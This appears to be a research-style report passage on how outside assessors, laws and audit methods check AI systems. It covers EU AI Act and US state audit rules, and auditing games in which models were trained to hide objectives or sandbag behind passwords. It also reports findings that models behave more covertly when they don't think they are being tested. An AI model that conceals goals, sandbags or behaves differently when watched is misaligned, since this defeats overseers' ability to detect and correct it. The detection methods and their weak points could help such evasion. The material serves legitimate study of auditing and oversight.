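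Wider access would also create difficulties. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to many interacting agents, adds sources of variance to the result at each step. She and Charnock are nevertheless among the researchers who argued for embedded assessments. Assessors with wider access will need more time and better methods to analyse what they see, but no method can recover evidence that a developer has withheld.

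The ban on Transluce's reporting about internal-only models is the hardest of the published restrictions to defend. A developer may use its newest models internally well before any customer can test them, and METR wanted deep access because it could not otherwise check how well a developer monitors such use. A fixed delay would protect OpenAI's legitimate interest in keeping an unreleased product confidential and still let the public learn the result.

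## Access by law: the EU AI Act and audit mandates in the United States

OpenAI's assessors see what OpenAI agrees to show them. A law can give inspectors access without a company's consent, and the European Union has gone furthest in legislating such access. Under its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, public authorities can obtain documents, data sets and code, and in some cases a model's weights. In the United States, Illinois has passed the first law that requires leading developers to hire an outside auditor. Many of these provisions are new or not yet in effect, so the best evidence of what an audit mandate achieves comes from a narrower law, New York City's rules on hiring algorithms.

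### What European inspectors can demand

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The hospital's ranking model would be high-risk because Annex III names emergency triage, and it may be a medical device as well. The Act puts most duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and lighter duties on the "deployer", the operator.

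National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. The authority is normally the financial supervisor for a bank's credit model and usually the data protection authority for police systems. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to give these authorities full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as the authority's task requires.

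Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons and must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have tried tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, and found them insufficient. An inspector who suspected that the ranking model underrates women's heart attacks would therefore start with the developer's test data and ask for code only if the data didn't settle the question. This order protects trade secrets and rarely hinders the inspection, because most questions about error rates don't need code. But the article doesn't mention weights or activations, which determine most of a trained model's behaviour, so an inspector who wanted white-box access would have to argue for it.

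Unlike embedded assessors, inspectors can also inspect premises unannounced and obtain products under a cover identity, and they may do both remotely. These powers come from an older EU regulation on market surveillance, which Article 74 of the AI Act extends to AI. An inspector who signs up as an ordinary customer gets the same version as other customers, which makes it harder for a developer to show only its best-behaved variant.

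The right of inspection depends on national authorities to exercise it, and member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a year later only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had formally notified the Commission of a single point of contact. Three more had done so subject to a final national decision.

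### Duties that continue after release

Article 72 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect evidence themselves, through *post-market monitoring*. They must gather and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. They use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an inspector can read it and ask why a provider did not collect data it had planned to collect.

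But the provider depends on the hospital to notice many mistakes, so Article 26 gives operators duties of their own. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the model, and ensure that any inputs it controls are relevant and representative. If the hospital has reason to think the model endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority.

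The hospital must also keep the model's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Unless other rules or the system's purpose require longer retention, an auditor who comes once a year could find that the hospital has lawfully deleted half of the year's logs.

*Serious incidents* trigger a separate duty. These are malfunctions or other events that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the Commission's 2025 draft guidance also counts indirect causes. A low ranking that delays a doctor could therefore qualify, even though the doctor made the decision.

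Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or the operator becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a *widespread infringement*, which harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

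The provider must investigate without delay and correct the fault, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Suppose a man with a heart attack dies after the model placed him near the end of the queue. The provider will want to change the ranking that night, which could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Once it has informed the authorities, it can make the change without waiting for permission. A careful provider would also save a copy of the faulty version, since informing the authorities doesn't preserve the evidence.

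Medical devices are an exception. If the ranking model is itself a medical device, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the man's death falls under the reporting rules for devices. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but anyone who counts AI incidents from Article 73 reports will miss many medical ones.

### New dates, and a gap between them

The EU postponed much of this before it took effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Operators' duties are postponed to the same dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The EU delayed the rules partly because its technical standards were late. The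 Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the first providers need them.

The delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act, which defines high-risk systems and sets the requirements for them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The articles on monitoring, incidents and inspection are in Chapter IX, and the general starting date remained 2 August 2026 under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

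Read literally, the Act already lets authorities inspect high-risk systems and ask for source code to check that they meet its requirements. But neither those requirements nor the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply yet, so it is hard to see how an authority could use these powers against an unwilling company before December 2027. The guidance on incident reports is also late. The Act set a deadline of August 2025, but the Commission only opened a consultation on a draft that September, and the Future of Privacy Forum had seen no final version when it described the Omnibus.

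### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Commission supervises *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. The Omnibus also gave the office sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same group. The AI Office would supervise a triage tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would generally supervise a tool that an unrelated firm built on the same model.

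The Commission can begin by asking providers, under Article 91, for the documentation they must keep and anything else needed to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for false or misleading answers.

If that information is not enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may also do so to investigate *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

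As a final step, the Commission may ask a provider under Article 93 to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. Providers that refuse access or ignore a requested measure face a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

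Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, is more specific. It allows the Commission to demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Access can include everything the provider's own employees can see. Altman pledged this level of access, but OpenAI's assessors say they did not get it.

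The regulation also deals with two weaknesses of the OpenAI agreements. The Commission can order a provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. It also chooses the experts itself. The provider can only submit reasoned objections, and the Commission may dismiss an expert because of them only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

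In judging an expert's independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone. That flexibility is probably necessary, because a strict ban could leave the Commission with independent experts who don't know how to test a frontier model. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will usually have had some contact with the companies.

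In an emergency, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. It may also reopen a closed case if a model's risks change significantly. That is a limited form of validity condition, because a clean result does not protect a provider whose model later becomes more dangerous. But Article 92 does not require the Commission to evaluate models at regular intervals or after each release.

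These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation took effect eight days later. The Commission's public work so far has been procedural, and no evaluation of a named model appears to have become public. It is too early to know whether the Commission will demand employee-level access or settle for a programming interface. Until it demands employee-level access, the broad wording of these powers is useful mainly as a threat, which gives a company that expects such a demand some reason to accept a voluntary assessment first.

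### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, instead leaves inspection to private auditors hired by the developers. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). These developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must also cover cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally.

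Illinois will require each qualifying company to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). AI auditing has few such standards, so the first auditors in Illinois will have to work out many of the standards themselves.

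According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor is in a better position than Transluce, which works with developers as a partner, because a developer that refuses the auditor access may break the law. But the model's weights may not be "reasonably necessary" for checking compliance with a framework. An auditor could make a strong case for direct tests if the developer had promised particular safeguards in its framework, but a much weaker one if it had promised only meetings and reports.

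The law also bars auditors from having any financial interest in the developer apart from their fee, which can't depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Developers still choose and pay their auditors.

The audit report must state whether the developer complied and recommend improvements (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to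 Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so publicity may be a greater concern.

The greatest limit of the Illinois audit is that the auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed a framework that the developer wrote. Law firms differ on the audit's scope. Skadden describes an audit of the Act's obligations in general, whereas DLA Piper and Wilson Sonsini describe an audit of the framework requirements. A company with a vague framework could pass every year without learning whether its model hides its intentions. The audit's conclusion would offer roughly the moderate assurance of Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2.

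When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, called for legal mandates for third-party evaluations in September 2026, NPR reported that no such laws existed. Illinois had already passed its law, but NPR probably didn't count it because an annual compliance audit is not an evaluation of a model, and the first audit was still more than a year away. NPR added that the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to.

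### New York, California and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Illinois has also adopted a 72-hour deadline, counted from when the developer learns of the incident, but shortens it to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York does not require independent audits, and neither did California when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compared the three states in July.

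California has since enacted two bills concerning AI auditors. As Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. The original version of SB 813, introduced the same year, would let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify developers who volunteered. Developers would have a defence against some lawsuits for as long as they remained certified. Neither original bill required frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit. Both addressed the supply of trustworthy auditors, which Illinois will need, and SB 813 used the legal defence as an incentive for developers, whereas Illinois threatens them with fines.

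On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The "or" seems to let a company choose a review of its procedures over a test of its models. The accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a sign that federal regulation was not coming for now. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed in September 2025 that developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

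| Measure | Who checks | Access owed | How often | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission or experts it appoints | Whatever suits the evaluation, up to weights and employee-level access | When the Commission decides | Corrective measures, withdrawal from the market, fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | A private auditor whom the developer pays | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Yearly from 2028 | Public summary; the attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
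| New York RAISE Act | State officials, from developers' disclosures | No independent audit | Incident reports within 72 hours | Civil penalties for breaking the law |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | No legal schedule | No legal penalty |

Recent experience shows why evaluators want a legal right to time as well as access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and got four. The AEF-1 standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". The American laws don't seem to change that for tests before release, since the Illinois audit is scheduled by date rather than by when a model launches.

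### What New York City's mandate achieved

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of *automated employment decision tools*, software that scores or sorts job applicants. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish the results and notify candidates. Employers who break the law face civil penalties.

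Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, because some used no automated hiring tool and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool counts. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

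The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the agency had found one. The 17 instances are not proven violations, but the gap suggests that the agency's checks were not very thorough.

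DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints. The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants were therefore often unaware that software had screened them, so they could not complain about it. The Comptroller's audit made 13 recommendations, most of which the agency agreed to adopt. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

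Illinois avoids part of this problem because its law covers developers based on their revenue and computing power. Only a few companies will qualify, and an attorney general can easily notice if one of them publishes no audit. Judging whether a published audit is any good will be much harder. The EU's high-risk rules are more likely to run into New York's problem, because they will cover many hospitals, employers and public agencies, and authorities will first have to learn which of them use a high-risk system.

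### Certificates that depend on live evidence

Yearly audits also leave long gaps, even if every company complies. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, proposes to close them with a scheme it calls *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. The organisation being audited first identifies its system's risks and turns them into measurable requirements. Throughout the system's life, software then collects evidence, such as data sets, model parameters, and measures of performance and robustness, and puts it into a common format. Outside auditors assess the evidence and report to a governing authority, which issues or revokes the certificate.

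The hospital's ranking model might be required to place at least 98 per cent of invented heart-attack patients in the top tenth of the queue. The software would run the test every night. If a new version scored 94 per cent, the auditor would see the drop the next morning, and the authority could revoke the certificate that week. The hospital would need a plan for ranking patients without the model, because a certificate that can be revoked that quickly is useful only if the hospital can stop relying on the model just as quickly.

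The scheme depends on choosing the right measurements. If nobody thought to include infants among the invented patients, the certificate would stay valid even if the model misjudged them. The evidence also comes from the developer's or operator's own systems, so someone has to check that the collecting software is connected to the model in use, because a company could cheat by feeding it results from a better model.

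Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, borrow a similar proposal from cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring of their defences. They compared 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that all relied mainly on documents and lacked the automation needed for continuous checks. Their own framework converts each piece of evidence into a pass or a fail and combines the results into a rating for a claim, a system or a whole organisation. It earned the top grade on a benchmark they also designed. They tried the framework by mapping Australia's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which shows that the method can be applied but not that it catches faults an ordinary audit would miss.

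Fraunhofer doesn't name any regulator that accepts its certificates. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems continuously, but it doesn't require an outside auditor to assess the data as it arrives. Certificates that the Act requires from an outside body last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems. The body can suspend or withdraw a certificate earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements. A live feed of evidence could help the body notice this, but the provider would still need an ordinary certificate to sell the system.

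## Looking inside the model: the hidden-objective auditing experiments

An auditor who gets a model's weights through a contract or a law still needs a method for finding faults in the model. Researchers test such methods with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a fault into a model and a second group, which doesn't know what the fault is, looks for it. The organisers know the fault, so they can check whether the second group is right. Nobody has a known answer to check against for a commercial model, so if its auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or the method may have missed a fault.

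### A game with one hidden objective

Several later auditing games build on one that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned *reward hacking*, which means pursuing high marks from the training grader even where those marks don't reflect what the developers wanted. They instilled this behaviour using documents that described it, and also trained the model to conceal its objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. Three of the teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

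People can therefore find a concealed objective, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often they will. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The game also didn't include a model without a concealed objective, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would report one that wasn't there.

An auditor in such a game can start from the model's behaviour, its training data or its activations. *Behavioural probing* means talking to the model, varying its instructions and looking for patterns. A model trained to keep a secret will usually deny having one, so auditors also try inputs that the secrecy training may not have covered. With *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My hidden goal is", and lets the model continue. With *user persona sampling*, which Marks and colleagues introduced,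 the auditor makes the model write the user's next message, because the model may have learned to keep the secret only in its own replies.

*Semantic search* finds passages in the training data by meaning rather than exact wording. An auditor who notices that a model praises its graders could search for documents about what graders like. This works only if the developer gives the auditor the data and the data contains readable traces of the fault.

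A *sparse autoencoder* helps an auditor interpret activations. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each word it processes, and most of them mean nothing individually. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers, h, as a sum of a few recognisable *features*:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, each f is the current strength of that pattern, and b is a constant. Training forces nearly all the f values to zero, so the auditor has only a short list of features to read. A person or another AI model labels each feature after looking at texts that activate it. These labels are guesses, and an auditor who takes them literally can draw wrong conclusions.

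Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay it, as *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, an agent used these tools to form a guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

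A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. If runs succeeded independently, four would have a 43 per cent chance of including at least one success. Pooling many runs did no better than that, perhaps because the agents shared the same weaknesses or because it was hard to tell the right guess from the wrong ones. Even 42 per cent may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had developed them on the same game.

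Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to uncovering a model's hidden objective. The result seemed encouraging for white-box auditing, but it came from a single model with a single objective.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

For a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them good evasions alone or by penalising confessions as well. The combinations produced 56 models.

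The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) and then offered ten guesses. Another model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate (per cent) |
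|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sets instructions, asks questions and follows up | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | The agent uses the technique by itself; in text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation | 34.5–35.0 |
| Prefilling with a helper | A second model writes many varied inputs for the technique | 51.6 |
| Persona sampling with a helper | As above | 53.2 |
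| Text completion with a helper | As above | 58.0 |
| Petri, an automated auditing tool | The agent reads summaries and transcripts of 50 suspicious test conversations | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds to the model's activations the difference between those for honest and dishonest answers | 22.3 |

The three best tools need only black-box techniques, though some commercial services may not offer them. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had been penalised for confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had also learned their behaviour from demonstrations, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

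Sheshadri and colleagues call one of the causes the *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence when researchers test it alone and still not help an auditor. Sometimes the agent never uses the tool, as happened in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion. Agents that could prefill the model's response often started it with words the model would probably have written anyway.

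Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and many used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. They more often found a model's habit of deferring to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri), but less often found a bias towards animal welfare (37 runs, compared with 60). Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

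An agent can also have the right evidence and misread it. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the same tool pointed the agent towards policy questions, which raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one of 16 runs to eight. Prefilling with a helper detected that bias in 15 of 16.

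White-box access may still be useful despite these results, because a skilled person might get more out of an autoencoder than Haiku 4.5 did. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But the success rates are also generous, because a regulator couldn't use a list of ten suspicions when at least nine are usually wrong. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often auditors miss faults but not how often they would wrongly report a fault in a sound model.

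### A harder game: models that hide their abilities

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran its own auditing game with the research organisation FAR.AI and included sound models in it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can detect *sandbagging*, which is concealing an ability during a test. A model that hides its skill at hacking, for example, might reach the public with weaker safeguards than it needs.

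A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It made two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbag, or deliberately underperform, unless a hidden password was present, so that the organisers could prove the models had the ability. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were sound. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises that required tools. Oak's password was a change in the indentation of the tool descriptions. Both sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, which look more natural than deliberate errors.

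The red team also planted harmless oddities to mislead the auditors. Maple sometimes switched between languages while reasoning. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives. Yew was an otherwise untouched small model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it appear larger.

The blue team, also three or four people, first had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models. It relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and correctly classified one of the five models. It was more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three sound models was sandbagging, although the rules for winning probably encouraged it to overstate its confidence. It declared that only Cedar should be deployed. It suspected Yew partly because it expected a model of that size to do better.

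The blue team had better evidence but didn't trust it. It had trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that turn a model's activations h into a score, w·h + b. The team chose the weights w so that the score was high when the model had been told to lie and low when it had been told to be honest. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, but double negatives also raised the scores, and the team couldn't separate the two effects.

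In a second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained each model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a test problem, then measured how much the model's score improved on the rest of that test. A model that lacks an ability should gain little from one example, while a model that is hiding the ability may suddenly show it. Cedar improved so much that the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent.

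Even so, the blue team got only two of the five models right. It ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking exercises. When the organisers did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, a gain that would probably have exposed it. The method also produced false alarms. Baobab gained ten points on a science test after a single example, though it was not hiding anything.

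After the game, the researchers tried other methods, now knowing which models had sandbagged. Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt whatever makes it underperform. They divided the best accuracy under noise by the normal accuracy, which gave an average of 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 where they performed well. The difference is real but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. Sparse autoencoders showed some suspicious features in Cedar and Oak. But the strongest feature in the original, honest Llama model was labelled as explaining a refusal of an unethical request. The model hadn't refused anything, and an auditor could easily have mistaken the feature for a sign of sandbagging.

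Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct example restored the hidden ability in every sandbagger, whereas detection also requires not flagging models that aren't sandbagging. They recommend that developers train models on examples of the tests themselves before measuring dangerous abilities. This advice is useful to a developer, but it doesn't help an outside auditor who has to say whether a model was concealing something.

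### What an interpretability audit requires

The games suggest that an auditor should first ask for access to the model's weights and activations, because probes and autoencoders use activations and the one-example test changes weights. The auditor also needs tools to interpret the activations. Taylor and colleagues used autoencoders that Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's assessors, had published for Llama, and noted that training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort. For a closed model, the developer would have to share its own autoencoder or provide the computing power to train one.

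Auditors may also need checkpoints from earlier in training, which Apollo Research wants outsiders to test. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model with hidden goals escapes detection only if it chooses well when to act on them and nobody can follow its reasoning. Apollo thinks such goals will likely be much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain. Outsiders could examine checkpoints while training continues, so the work need not delay a release.

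The argument for giving auditors training data is that Anthropic's agents needed it to win, but developers guard this data closely. Apollo Research suggests starting with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also run the auditor's search prompts over the data and return only the scores. The auditor would then see no raw text, but would almost certainly need to see some to improve the prompts.

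Apollo also wants a log of the developer's interventions. A developer that never penalises a model's chain of thought may still respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on more pleasant reasoning. Enough of these repairs could have the same effect as penalising it, and nobody could see this from the data alone.

The blue team ran short of time even though the game had only five models and a fixed list of tests. It had 240 person-hours in total, or 48 for each model, and missed Oak because it didn't get round to one experiment. An auditor of a frontier model would have many more possible faults to consider.

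The auditor also needs models with known planted faults, and sound models for comparison, to measure the method's error rates. *False negatives* are faults that the method misses, and *false positives* are sound models that it flags. Suppose a method catches 80 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound ones. If five models in a hundred are faulty, it will flag four of those and 19 sound ones, so more than four in five flagged models will be sound.

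Measuring these rates takes many models. To show a miss rate below 10 per cent, an auditor would have to catch the planted fault in 36 models out of 36, by the same formula that gave 368 clean attempts for a failure rate below 1 per cent. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, counting an earlier practice round, and said they couldn't estimate detection rates. With a newer method, an auditor trains a limited part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, then judges from how it learns whether the behaviour was already there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) states that the method's error rates are not established. An auditor therefore shouldn't sign a finding that rests on such a method alone.

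Faults must be planted carefully for a test of an auditor to be fair. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a design close to what the hospital needs. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, audits models that predict medical outcomes, and it can only send them invented patients and read their scores. The researchers added each flaw inside the software that answers these queries. For all 32 models, they checked that the flawed version replies in the same form as the clean one, so that an odd error message couldn't give away the flaw. They also had the auditor examine two clean models with the weights available, which can show whether deeper access leads to false alarms.

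Anthropic has applied the same principle to a light version of its pre-release audit. A human auditor and an AI agent had to pick out three saboteurs from five models. The saboteurs deleted data or broke code during Anthropic's internal use but had no training in avoiding detection. Success would show that the audit works in basic cases, which is sensible to establish before relying on it for harder ones.

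### Evaluation awareness and the case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An auditor with black-box access can't run this experiment, because it requires changing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there.

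The problem already affects real audits. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5 per cent of cases, whereas the model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns related to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. Apollo Research cites these findings as evidence that reading a model's reasoning is no longer enough. However, Apollo gives no false-alarm rate for the detection tools, and with figures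 this low, a modest number of false alarms could explain much of the gap.

Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also says that if a developer can steer its model into treating a test as real use, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, it wants outsiders to get every kind of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. It says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Apollo sells evaluations and wrote the piece with AVERI, which promotes audits, so both would benefit from the access they recommend.

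The argument is most convincing where the auditor needs to change something. An auditor can only find out how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts a result by raising or lowering that awareness and watching the behaviour, as the o3 experiment did. But this doesn't always require activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a marker that responds strongly to signs of a test. Adding a sentence to the model's instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero. Adding vectors to the activations worked less well. Telling the model that it was in deployment also worked less well, possibly because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

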